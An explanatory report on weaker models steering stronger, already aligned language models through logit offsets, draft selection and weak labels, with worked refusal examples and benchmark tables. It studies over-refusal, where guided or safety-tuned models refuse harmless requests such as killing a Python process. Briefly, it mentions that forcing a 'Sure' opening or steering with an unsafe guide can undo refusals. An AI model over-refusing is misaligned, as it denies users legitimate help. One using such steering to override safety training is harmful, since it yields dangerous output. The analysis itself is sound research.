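# Interference when a weaker model guides a stronger model that is already aligned

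## What it means for a weaker model to guide a stronger one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are expensive to retrain and hard to supervise. Researchers therefore often steer a large model with a cheaper guide, which can be a small language model, a model that scores responses, or training labels from a less capable source. The large model is called the target model. Researchers first used many of these methods on targets that had no training in helpfulness or safety, so the guide added something they lacked. The guide can also make a target worse if the target has already had such training.

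A programmer who asks "How can I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions that look dangerous but are not, pairs killing a Python process with killing a person to see whether a model can tell them apart. A capable chat model explains in a few lines how to find the process's ID number and pass it to the kill command. A small model with heavy safety training may instead give the reply that *Think Before Refusal* (2025) records from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities." If that small model adjusts the large model's choice of words as it writes, the large model opens with "I'm sorry" and refuses too.

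This case is constructed, but it is close to a real experiment. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used a safety-tuned TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to steer Llama-2-13b-chat, which was already aligned and about twelve times larger. They write that combining the models in the straightforward way leads to over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Their supporting test measured school mathematics and resistance to attack, but not refusals of harmless questions, so their remark makes the constructed case plausible without demonstrating it.

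### How a chat model comes to answer or refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. Early tokens are especially important because aligned models refuse mainly through their first few words, such as "I cannot", as Wang, Zhu and Cheng note from earlier research. An attacker who forces the response to begin with "Sure" can often get the rest of the answer. A guide that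 changes only the opening word may also determine whether the user gets an answer.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and a model with no other training is called untuned. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the untuned Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then runs on into a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Further training usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate. People then compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them. The reward model estimates the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r(A) −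 r(B)), where r is the score and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", which matters later in this report, when reward models act as guides.

A target model is "already aligned" if it was trained to follow instructions and to behave safely and helpfully before anyone added the guide. Alignment is a matter of degree, and one way it goes wrong is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but those requests also contain harmless wording. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the model learns both kinds of wording as triggers. If so, "how can I kill" could set off a refusal whatever noun comes next.

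Both small and large models sometimes refuse safe requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives an example from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b-chat, the largest model of its family, fully refused 38% of their 250 safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing Meta's default system prompt cut those figures to 14% and 15.6%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages are no guide to current systems, but one cannot assume that the larger model in a pair is the one with good judgment about refusals.

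### The three channels of guidance

**Changing token scores.** At each step, the guide changes the target's logits, the scores for each possible next token, before the software picks one. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. One averages the two models' logits. The other adds an offset to each of the target's logits, usually calculated by comparing a small model before and after tuning. A multiplier called the guidance strength sets how much the guide counts, and setting it to zero leaves the target unchanged.

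**Choosing among drafts.** The target writes several complete or partial responses, and the guide chooses among them. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, a reward model scores N finished drafts and the user sees the one with the highest score. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) describes a more elaborate search in which a half-billion-parameter model guides larger models, some untuned and some instruction-tuned.

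**Supplying training labels.** The guide's judgments become training data and change the target permanently. Labels from a guide less capable than the target are called weak labels. Researchers hope the target will learn what the labels are meant to teach without copying the guide's mistakes, a result called weak-to-strong generalization.

A guide that only chooses among the target's drafts cannot make it give a refusal it would never have drafted, but a guide that adds a large enough offset can make any token the most likely one. Switching off either kind of guide restores the original target. Training on weak labels changes the target itself, so removing the guide afterwards does not undo its effect.

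### What counts as interference

Interference occurs when the target gets a question right on its own but does worse on it when guided. Establishing it requires running the target alone, the guide alone, and the two together on the same question. A poor guided score is not enough, because the target may do just as poorly alone. A mistake by the guide is not enough either, because the target may still answer correctly.

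| Target alone | Guide alone | Together | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Interference; the guide's error has probably carried over |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Interference, with the fault likely in the method of combining them |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The target's answer survived the guidance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The guidance helped |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The target had nothing to lose |

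Published experiments rarely present their results this way. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) comes closer than most by plotting the guided score minus the unguided score on six benchmarks. For some pairs the difference is negative, meaning that the target did better alone. The targets were unaligned, so these drops don't show an aligned model losing what its alignment training taught it. The guides were smaller than the targets (for instance, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma steered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen), but size is only a proxy for ability. Determining which model was weaker on a given benchmark requires the guide's own score on it.

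Average accuracy can also hide interference. Suppose a target answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone and 82 with guidance. The guide may have fixed two answers and broken none, or fixed ten and broken eight. In the second case, the guide interfered on eight questions even though accuracy rose. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the answers question by question. If tokens are sampled at random, each question also needs several runs, because the target sometimes changes its answer even without a guide.

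### Overriding and diluting

Guidance can damage a behavior by overriding it, so that it flips, or by diluting it, so that it becomes less likely or less good. An example with invented numbers shows how small the difference between the two can be. Suppose the target is about to answer the Python question and gives the opening word "To" a probability of 0.80, "Sorry" 0.05, and everything else a combined 0.15. The guide's offset adds 2 to the logit of "Sorry" and nothing to the others.

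At a guidance strength of 1, "Sorry" rises to 0.28 and "To" falls to 0.61, which is dilution. Software that always takes the most probable token will still answer the question, so a test run that way would show no change, but software that samples tokens according to their probabilities will open with "Sorry" more than a quarter of the time. At a strength of 2, the offset becomes 4, "Sorry" reaches 0.74 and "To" drops to 0.22, so the behavior has flipped. The two tokens are equally likely when the offset equals the logarithm of 0.80/0.05, about 2.8.

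KL divergence measures how far the guidance has moved the target. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. With the guided distribution as P and the unguided one as Q, the divergence rises sharply when guidance puts probability on tokens that were unlikely under the unguided target. In the example, it is 0.28 at the lower strength and 1.66 at the higher. The formula doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. If the question had really been about killing a person, the same 1.66 would have been a welcome correction. A large divergence can still serve as a warning, at least in training. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which a model's forgetting of earlier tasks tracked its KL divergence from its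 starting point (R² of 0.96). The experiments didn't involve a weaker guide, and the finding is about drift in general.

A small intervention can be enough to really override a model's behavior. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) put the Python question to Olmo-3-7B-Base, an untuned model, which answered in all eight attempts, but adding a short token cue could make it refuse. That experiment had no guide. Evidence with both a guide and an aligned target comes from attacks. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites work in which an unsafe 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 steered the safe 70-billion-parameter version into harmful output. This shows that a smaller guide can override an aligned target, but not how often a well-meant guide does so by accident.

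The stronger model may also still be able to give an answer that the guidance has overridden. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) finds that when aligned models over-refuse, the tokens that would begin a proper answer are still among their candidates, but the models fail to select them. Those models had no guide, but if guided refusals work the same way, reducing the guidance should bring the answer back.

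Dilution is harder to spot, and it compounds. Suppose a mathematics problem has 50 steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. If the target gets each step right with probability 0.99, it solves the problem about 60% of the time. Guidance that lowers that probability to 0.97 barely changes any one step but cuts the success rate to about 22%. The partial refusals that Röttger and colleagues counted are a milder form of dilution, in which the user gets the answer with an unnecessary warning.

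### Weaker does not mean worse aligned

The evidence on model size suggests that a weaker guide need not be inferior in every respect. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) scored knowledge and honesty separately by asking models factual questions neutrally and then under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). They attribute high honesty scores largely to design decisions and fine-tuning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how faithfully models handle material they disagree with, and found a shortfall of 7.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 26.1 for the 70-billion-parameter one. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, a score on hard science questions rose from 62.1% to 91.9%,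 but resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not improve.

Other properties do improve with size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, sorts published trends by type of risk and finds some worsening, some improving and some flat. Most of the evidence comes from comparing two to five sizes within one model family. For example, larger models have been more sycophantic but also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy more closely.

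Calling one model "weaker" than another requires specifying a measure. The TinyLlama guide scores very low on school mathematics, but its extra training taught it to keep refusing after an attacker has written the start of a harmful answer. On that measure, the target, Llama-2-13b-chat, is the weaker model. The guide works as intended when it makes the target refuse a harmful request that the target would otherwise have granted, but it interferes when it makes the target get a sum wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Both can easily happen in the same experiment.

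### Why an untuned target is only indirect evidence

Much of the research on guidance steers untuned models, and its results apply only partly to aligned ones. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, one offset method achieves up to 73% of the helpfulness that fine-tuning the large model itself would have brought. An aligned target has already been fine-tuned, so most of that gain is no longer available, but guidance still risks making the model worse.

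The same offset is also applied to different probabilities when the target is already aligned. In the worked example, the target gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.05, and an offset of 2 did not flip the answer. Suppose alignment training had raised "Sorry" to 0.20 and left "To" at 0.65. The crossing point would fall to about 1.2, and the same offset would produce a refusal. Alignment training could equally have raised the probability of "To", so that flipping the answer would take a larger offset. Finding out which happens requires an experiment on an aligned model rather than an untuned one.

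Tests on an untuned target can still reveal some of the damage a guide does, because the target already has knowledge and mathematical skill to lose. It may also answer harmless questions well, as the Olmo model did. If a guide damages these abilities in an untuned model, there is reason to suspect it with any target.

A model's label doesn't reliably show which kind of target an experiment used. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also describes "interference" from uncertain supervisors, calls the frozen model it steers the "base model", though that phrase usually means an untuned model. "Instruct" in a model's name is not conclusive either. The original Mistral-7B-Instruct refused almost none of the safe questions in XSTest, and it complied with more of the unsafe ones than any other model tested. It had learned to follow instructions but had very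 little safety behavior for a guide to disturb.

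## Proxy tuning when the large model has already been tuned

Proxy tuning calculates a logit offset from two small models, one tuned and one untuned. Researchers designed it for untuned large models, where the offset substitutes for the missing training. The same offset can be applied to a chat model, but there it adds a second round of tuning to the first, and the two may conflict.

### How the offset works

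The method needs a large target, a small tuned model, and the same small model as it was before tuning. In the original version all three must share a vocabulary. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the three models on the prompt and the text so far, and collects a logit from each for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It subtracts the small untuned model's logits from the small tuned model's. The result is the logit offset, which shows how far tuning raised or lowered each token's score in the small model.
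3. It multiplies the offset by the guidance strength α and adds it to the target's logits.
4. It turns the sums into probabilities, picks a token, and starts again.

As a formula:

z_guided = z_target + α · (z_small tuned − z_small untuned)

The subtraction distinguishes this method from averaging two models. If the small model gives a wrong answer the same score before and after tuning, the two scores cancel and the error doesn't reach the target. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small untuned model spreads its probability over his birth year and two cities. Tuning moves it towards the cities, but it can't pick the right one. The large untuned model has the facts but may give the year. The offset rules out the year, and the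 large model's knowledge determines the city.

Mitchell and colleagues named the technique emulated fine-tuning and used it mainly to study what each stage of training contributes. A few months later, *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presented the same equation, with α fixed at 1, as a practical substitute for tuning a large model.

### Results on untuned targets

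Mitchell and colleagues tested the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with GPT-4 grading the answers. Steering a large untuned model with a small pair mostly improved factual accuracy, while steering a small untuned model with a large pair mostly improved helpfulness. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on the size of the pretrained model, and helpfulness mostly on the size of the models that supplied the tuning.

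Liu, Han and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter version. On average, the guidance closed 88% of the gap between the untuned model and Meta's chat version.

| Test (%) | 7B guide alone | Untuned 70B alone | Untuned 70B, guided | 70B chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
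| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

The guide was a tenth of the target's size but did better than the target on all five measures, so by those measures it wasn't the weaker model. It would have been weaker than the chat version on three of them, but Liu, Han and colleagues used the chat version only for comparison and never steered it.

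The need for a shared vocabulary used to limit which models could be paired. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by converting each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit of text about the size of one English letter. The method finds the token sequences that fit the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. All the models' predictions then cover the same small set of options. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair raised the untuned Llama-3.1-8B from 55.3% to 76.6% on school mathematics. The guide alone scored 51.9%, slightly below the untuned target. On a test of instruction-following, the guided model and the guide alone both scored 33.5%, while the untuned target scored less than 1%.

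### Why an aligned target is different

Developers commonly tune a model to earn a high reward r while staying close to its starting point. They choose the tuned distribution π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π ‖ π_untuned)

where x is the prompt, y is a whole response, D is the KL divergence and β sets how heavily straying counts against the model. The best possible solution is known exactly:

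π_tuned(y|x) = π_untuned(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Tuning multiplies the untuned model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), and the constant Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r/β = log π_tuned − log π_untuned, plus a constant shared by all responses. The difference between the small tuned and untuned models' log probabilities is therefore an implicit reward.

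Mitchell and colleagues point out that one can read any tuned model this way, even if its developers never wrote down a reward. The implicit reward favors whatever tuning made more likely. If safety training taught the small model to refuse questions about killing Python processes, its implicit reward favors those refusals, and the offset will pass them on to the large model.

Suppose the target has already had tuning with reward r_T and penalty β_T, and the guide's tuning had r_G and β_G. Multiplying the factors together gives

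π_guided(y|x) ∝ π_untuned target(y|x) · exp( r_T/β_T + α · r_G/β_G )

An untuned target has no r_T term, so the guided model approximates a large model tuned on the guide's reward alone. When the target is aligned, the guided model optimizes the sum of both terms, so a preference they share counts twice. Opposed preferences partly cancel, and the larger term determines which one remains.

The formula's result depends on how far each round of tuning moved its own model, not on which model is more capable. Heavy safety training on a 1-billion-parameter guide can therefore outweigh a weaker preference in a 70-billion-parameter target.

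Mitchell and colleagues also deliberately combined two rewards. They tuned one 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then mixed the two offsets with weights of λ and 1 − λ. Changing λ smoothly traded helpfulness against harmlessness on requests such as how to steal a neighbor's guitars. Because the weights summed to 1, any preference the two models shared counted only once. By contrast, adding an offset to an aligned target keeps the target's own tuning at full weight and adds the guide's tuning to it. Someone with access to the target's untuned version could scale down the target's tuning to compensate, but ordinary proxy tuning doesn't include this step.

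The same formula also describes the result of starting from the aligned target and maximizing the guide's reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from the target. Of all the distributions with the same expected guide reward, the guided distribution is the closest to the aligned target. Interference is therefore confined to behavior that the guide's tuning changed, such as when to refuse, and the target's other behavior should mostly survive.

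### What happens when a preference counts twice

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, in effect tested double counting on its own. They combined the logits of a model before and after alignment training as λ · aligned + (1 − λ) · unaligned. They proved that this combination, when applied to whole responses, is equivalent to retraining the model with a penalty of β/λ instead of β. Setting λ to 2 adds the aligned model's own offset (aligned − unaligned) to it at a strength of 1. The target is then already aligned, and its guide is no weaker than the target and never disagrees with it.

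Doubling did no obvious harm in these experiments. In a summarization task, values of λ above 1 produced summaries that a judge model preferred to those of the ordinary aligned model, which suggests that the original training had not changed the model enough. In another task, a version of Google's PaLM 2 did well at rewriting lists of arguments as prose without inventing anything when λ was 2, but at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray fragments. The chat model Zephyr-7B still warned against making a fake credit card at λ = 10, though its sentences were becoming incoherent. How much extra weight a model can tolerate presumably depends on how much its first round of tuning had already changed it.

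Liu, Han and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied the guidance strength on an untuned target from 0.2 to 2. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of true answers kept rising with the strength, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that too much tuning makes a model more likely to decline to answer. An aligned target has already been tuned, so its share of informative answers might peak at a lower strength, but the experiment didn't include one.

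### Why the sum is only approximate

The derivation applies to whole responses, but the software generates one token at a time. Calculating Z(x) exactly would require a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible, so Mitchell and colleagues and Liu, Guo and colleagues both normalize the probabilities at each token instead. The resulting distribution can differ from the one defined by the true sum of rewards.

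Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target opens half of its responses with a direct answer and half with a clarifying question, and that 90% of its direct answers are right. Tuning didn't change how often the small model uses each opening, but it raised the accuracy of its direct answers from 50% to 90%. The small pair therefore multiplies the weight of a right answer by 1.8 and of a wrong one by 0.2. If these multipliers were applied to whole responses, direct answers would have a weight of 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64, against 1 for clarifying questions, and their share would rise to 62%. Sampling token by token leaves the share at 50%, because the offset on the opening token is zero and the later offsets apply only after the opening has been chosen.

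The same can happen with refusals, because the offset on "Sorry" does not depend on how well the target would have answered.

The approximation can be close in practice. Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained models at several penalties and found that the token-by-token version performed much like the retrained models, even for λ above 1. But those offsets came from the target's own training, so the experiments provide little evidence about a pair that differs from the target in size and behavior.

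*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) proves that unless the training penalty is a "barrier function", no method of combining tuned models at decoding can guarantee a good result, and the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. KL divergence qualifies because its slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. A model tuned under some other penalty still has an implicit reward, but it may not be the reward its developers intended.

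### A worked example of a refusal

This example uses invented numbers and treats the opening of a response as a choice between refusing and answering. The log-odds of refusing are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of answering. An offset adds directly to the log-odds.

Suppose that before any tuning, the large model would refuse a harmless question 20% of the time (log-odds −1.386). Alignment training made it answer such questions more often, lowering the log-odds of refusal by 1 to −2.386, so the aligned target refuses 8.4% of the time. The small model also started at 20%, but heavy safety training raised its refusal rate to 70% (log-odds +0.847), so its offset is +2.233.

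At full strength, the guided target's log-odds of refusing are −2.386 + 2.233 = −0.153, so it refuses 46% of the time. At half strength it refuses 22%. The target's own training gave some protection, since the full offset would have raised the untuned large model's refusal rate to 70%. But that training lowered the log-odds of refusing by only 1, while the guide raised them by 2.233, so the net effect was more refusal.

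When the aligned target already refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, the same offset raises that to 99.4%. The two models agree here, and the gain is only about 4 points because the refusal rate was already close to 100%.

This trade-off depends on how many requests are harmful. If 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful, and the figures above hold for all 1,000, the guide adds roughly 370 needless refusals and prevents less than one harmful answer. A better guide would have a large offset on harmful requests and almost none on harmless ones, but over-refusing models fail to make that distinction.

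Cancellation also works in the other direction, which is how the unsafe guide described in the survey by Wang and colleagues could undo an aligned model's refusals.

### Tests on targets that were already tuned

Liu, Han and colleagues tried one aligned target, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose training data stopped in September 2021. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about later news. Their guide was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 further trained on articles retrieved for those questions. The guide was weaker, scoring 37.2% to GPT-3.5's 54.2%, but GPT-3.5 scored 56.5% with its guidance.

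This is good evidence that a weaker guide can help an aligned model when its offset carries something the target lacks, in this case recent news. The test is narrow, though, because the software adjusted only the four answer letters, so the guide could not introduce a refusal. The gain of about 80 questions out of nearly 3,500 is net of any answers the guide spoiled.

*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance on reasoning tasks. One of its targets was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which its developers had already tuned on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The guide was a 1.5-billion-parameter model with additional reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the guide scored 30.0%, the target 45.8%, and the two together 47.5%. On the 2025 edition, guidance raised the target's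 score from 35.0% to 37.9%. Each edition has 30 problems and the models tried each one eight times, so the gains amount to four and seven extra correct attempts out of 240.

How the offset was built matters more than the size of the gain. The small model that was subtracted had been through the same kind of distillation as the target, so the offset contained only what reinforcement learning had added afterwards. The training that the guide and the target shared cancelled out and was not applied twice. Anyone steering a tuned model could do the same, provided that a small model exists from the matching stage of training.

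Zhang and colleagues also steered three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct, with a 1.5-billion-parameter guide from the Qwen family. All three improved on a standard set of mathematics problems, with EXAONE gaining 25.9 percentage points. These models had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, which the guide specialized in. The guide was at least 21 times smaller than the models it steered, but it may not have been weaker at competition-style mathematics. None of these tests measured safety or refusals.

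Gains like these can come with new mistakes. In some failures that Zhang and colleagues examined, the guided model incorrectly flagged contradictions in its own work and abandoned a sound line of reasoning. They tried to prevent this by training the guide on examples that ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one. In some examples, the correct solution came from the target and the incorrect one from the guide, which teaches the guide to leave good answers alone. In the others, the guide's solution was correct and the target's was incorrect.

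They compared the variants on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, using an untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen target that scored 57.2% alone and a weaker guide that scored 51.2%. With both kinds of example, the guided target reached 63.7%. Without the examples that protect the target's answers, it scored 57.2%, the same as with no guide. With only those examples, it fell to 51.9%. A guide trained simply to imitate the target's correct solutions gave the worst result, 44.7%. Evidently a guide that preserves the target's strengths must also add something useful, or its offset is mostly noise.

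### When a weak guide drags the target down

The cancellation that makes proxy tuning attractive can fail when the small model is very weak. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, steered the untuned 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama models, tuning a separate one for each test.

| Test (%) | 1.1B guide alone | Untuned 13B alone | Guided, strength fixed at 1 | Guided, strength varied |
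|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.0 | 46.1 | 31.5 | 37.1 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 37.3 | 51.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 33.7 | 36.4 | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| School mathematics | 12.5 | 6.9 | 16.9 | 18.3 |

On the first two tests, the guide was much weaker than the target and lowered its scores by 14.7 and 11.4 points, even though tuning had improved the small model itself, raising its MMLU score from 25.0% to 37.3%. A likely reason is that the untuned small model was only guessing, since 25% is the chance score on four-option questions. Its predictions didn't strongly favor any answer, so subtracting them left the tuned model's wrong answers in the offset along with its right ones. A 7-billion-parameter pair, which was better than the target on both tests, raised both scores.

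A weak guide can still help. On TriviaQA, the guide scored slightly below the target but still raised the target's score by 12 points. The test accepts only exact answers, and an untuned model often misses the expected format, so much of that gain may come from better formatting. An aligned target would probably have less to gain from this.

The last column shows the remedy that Fan and colleagues propose, called dynamic logit fusion, which sets the guidance strength afresh for each token. They assume that tuning should move a large model about as far as it moved the small one. If Q and Q_t are the small model's distributions before and after tuning, and P and P_g are the target's before and after guidance, the method looks for the strength that minimizes

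( D(P_g‖P) − D(Q_t‖Q) )² + ( D(P‖P_g) − D(Q‖Q_t) )²

The method tries values from 0 to 2, for instance in steps of 0.1, and keeps the best. The search adds very little time to ordinary proxy tuning, which takes more than twice as long as running the 13-billion-parameter model alone. The method recovered 5.6 of the 14.7 points lost on TruthfulQA and 8.4 of the 11.4 lost on MMLU, but the target would still have done better on both with no guide.

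The method helps, for example, if tuning moved the small model from 98% to 99.5% in favor of some token (these numbers are again invented). The change in probability is small, but it produces an offset of 1.4, which is enough to move an undecided target from 50% to 80%. Because the small model's probability barely changed, dynamic fusion sets the strength to 0.2, and the target moves only to 57%.

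Dynamic fusion doesn't resolve a conflict between guide and target, however, because it matches the size of their movements regardless of whether the target was already right. In the refusal example, safety training raised the small model's refusal rate on the harmless question from 20% to 70%. To move the target equally far, dynamic fusion would choose a strength of 1.1, and the target would refuse the question 52% of the time instead of 46%. If the small model also moved from 20% to 70% on the harmful request, the strength would rise to its maximum of 2, because a target that already refuses 95% of the time can barely move further.

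## Small models guiding chat models: adding scores or choosing among drafts

The tuned targets in the previous section answered questions about news and mathematics. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used small models to guide chat models answering general requests, and compared two ways of using the same guide. One adds the guide's offset to the target's logits, as in proxy tuning. The other uses the guide to choose among passages the target has drafted, without changing the logits. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind today's, but the large ones had already received instruction training, and most had also received safety training.

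### How chunk-level beam search works

Both methods use a pair of small models that differ only in preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse responses. The guide's score for a piece of text is the implicit reward from the previous section, here the text's log probability under the small model after preference training minus its log probability before. The small model had already learned to follow instructions before preference training, so the score leaves out what it learned from that earlier training.

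Best-of-N sampling applies the score once, to N finished responses, while chunk-level beam search applies it during generation. The search's settings are the number of drafts to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each draft (K), and the chunk length in tokens (L).

1. The software starts with W copies of the prompt.
2. The target writes K continuations of each one, L tokens long, sampling as it normally would.
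3. The small pair scores all W × K partial responses.
4. The software keeps the W partial responses with the highest scores and discards the rest.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until every surviving draft is complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

For 70-billion-parameter targets, Zhou and colleagues set W and K to 2 and L to 30. A 300-token answer therefore took ten rounds, with four candidates in each. Best-of-N is the special case where W is 1, K is N, and one chunk holds the whole response. They always set N to W × K, so both methods had the same number of drafts to choose from.

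The search needs only the target's text, not its logits, so it works when the two models have different vocabularies, and even when the target is available only through a company's interface. The paper's version of the offset method required a shared vocabulary, which limited it to the Llama 2 targets.

There is a mathematical reason for scoring unfinished text. If the small model's preference training was optimal, its score for a partial response equals the change in the expected final reward. That expectation assumes that the small model writes the rest, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the guided target may not achieve it. If the target opens with an approach that it could finish but the small model could not, the score may also be too low, and the software may discard a draft that would have led to a good answer.

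### Results on AlpacaEval

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests on which GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one of its own. Scores are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for longer answers, and 50% would mean parity with GPT-4 Turbo. The two guides, Zephyr and Tülu 2, each had 7 billion parameters. On their own, Zephyr scored 13.20% and Tülu 2 scored 9.46%.

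| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Alone | Zephyr, offsets | Zephyr, best-of-N | Zephyr, search | Tülu, offsets | Tülu, best-of-N | Tülu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.08 | 9.05 | 13.11 | 13.65 | 10.07 | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.18 | 15.54 | 17.57 | 19.10 | 16.58 | 16.73 | 19.04 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | – | 25.35 | 27.17 | – | 22.42 | 25.96 |
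| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.42 | – | 36.60 | 37.92 | – | 35.96 | 39.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.00 | – | 19.59 | 20.07 | – | 18.60 | 19.80 |

The four Llama targets were already aligned, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had at least been trained to follow instructions. But Zephyr outscored Llama-2-7b-chat, so that pairing is not a case of a weak model guiding a strong one, and Tülu trailed the same target by only 0.6 points. Both guides were clearly weaker than the larger Llama 2 model and the two Llama 3 models. They also trailed GPT-3.5 on the length-adjusted score, but without the adjustment Zephyr was slightly ahead of it, at 11.00% to 10.58%.

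Search raised every target's win rate, by 2.9 to 4.7 points. The largest gain came when the lower-scoring guide, Tülu, guided Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whose own win rate was 25 points higher than Tülu's. Preference training had barely raised Tülu's own win rate, from 9.03% to 9.46%. Evidently, a guide can rank a stronger model's drafts usefully even if its own responses are poor.

The gains don't seem to come from the extra drafting alone. As a control, Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary beam search with no guide, which keeps the drafts to which the target model assigns the highest probability. Llama-2-70b-chat fell from 16.18% to 16.01% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.92% to 21.93%, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose slightly to 34.91%.

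### Small differences and missing measurements

In three comparisons, a weaker guide barely changed the stronger model's AlpacaEval score. Offsets from Zephyr lowered Llama-2-70b-chat's score by 0.6 points, offsets from Tülu raised it by 0.4, and best-of-N with Tülu lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 0.5. These results came without error bars, so the two losses are not clear evidence of interference.

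*Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping group, tested Llama-2-70b-chat again with the Tülu pair. The unguided target scored 16.93%, 0.75 points more than before, so differences of half a point are too small to show either help or harm. Offsets lowered the score to 16.07% instead of raising it. Search still raised it, to 18.57%, but its advantage over the unguided target shrank from 2.9 points to 1.6. Adding offsets to the search brought the score down to 17.38%.

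The offset results also benefited from some selection, because Zhou and colleagues tried four strengths and reported the best. For Zephyr, they list the best as 0.25, but it is unclear how strong the guidance was. Their printed formula divides the offset by this number, which would make the strength 4. Liu, Zhou and colleagues multiply by the corresponding number, which would make the strength 0.25.

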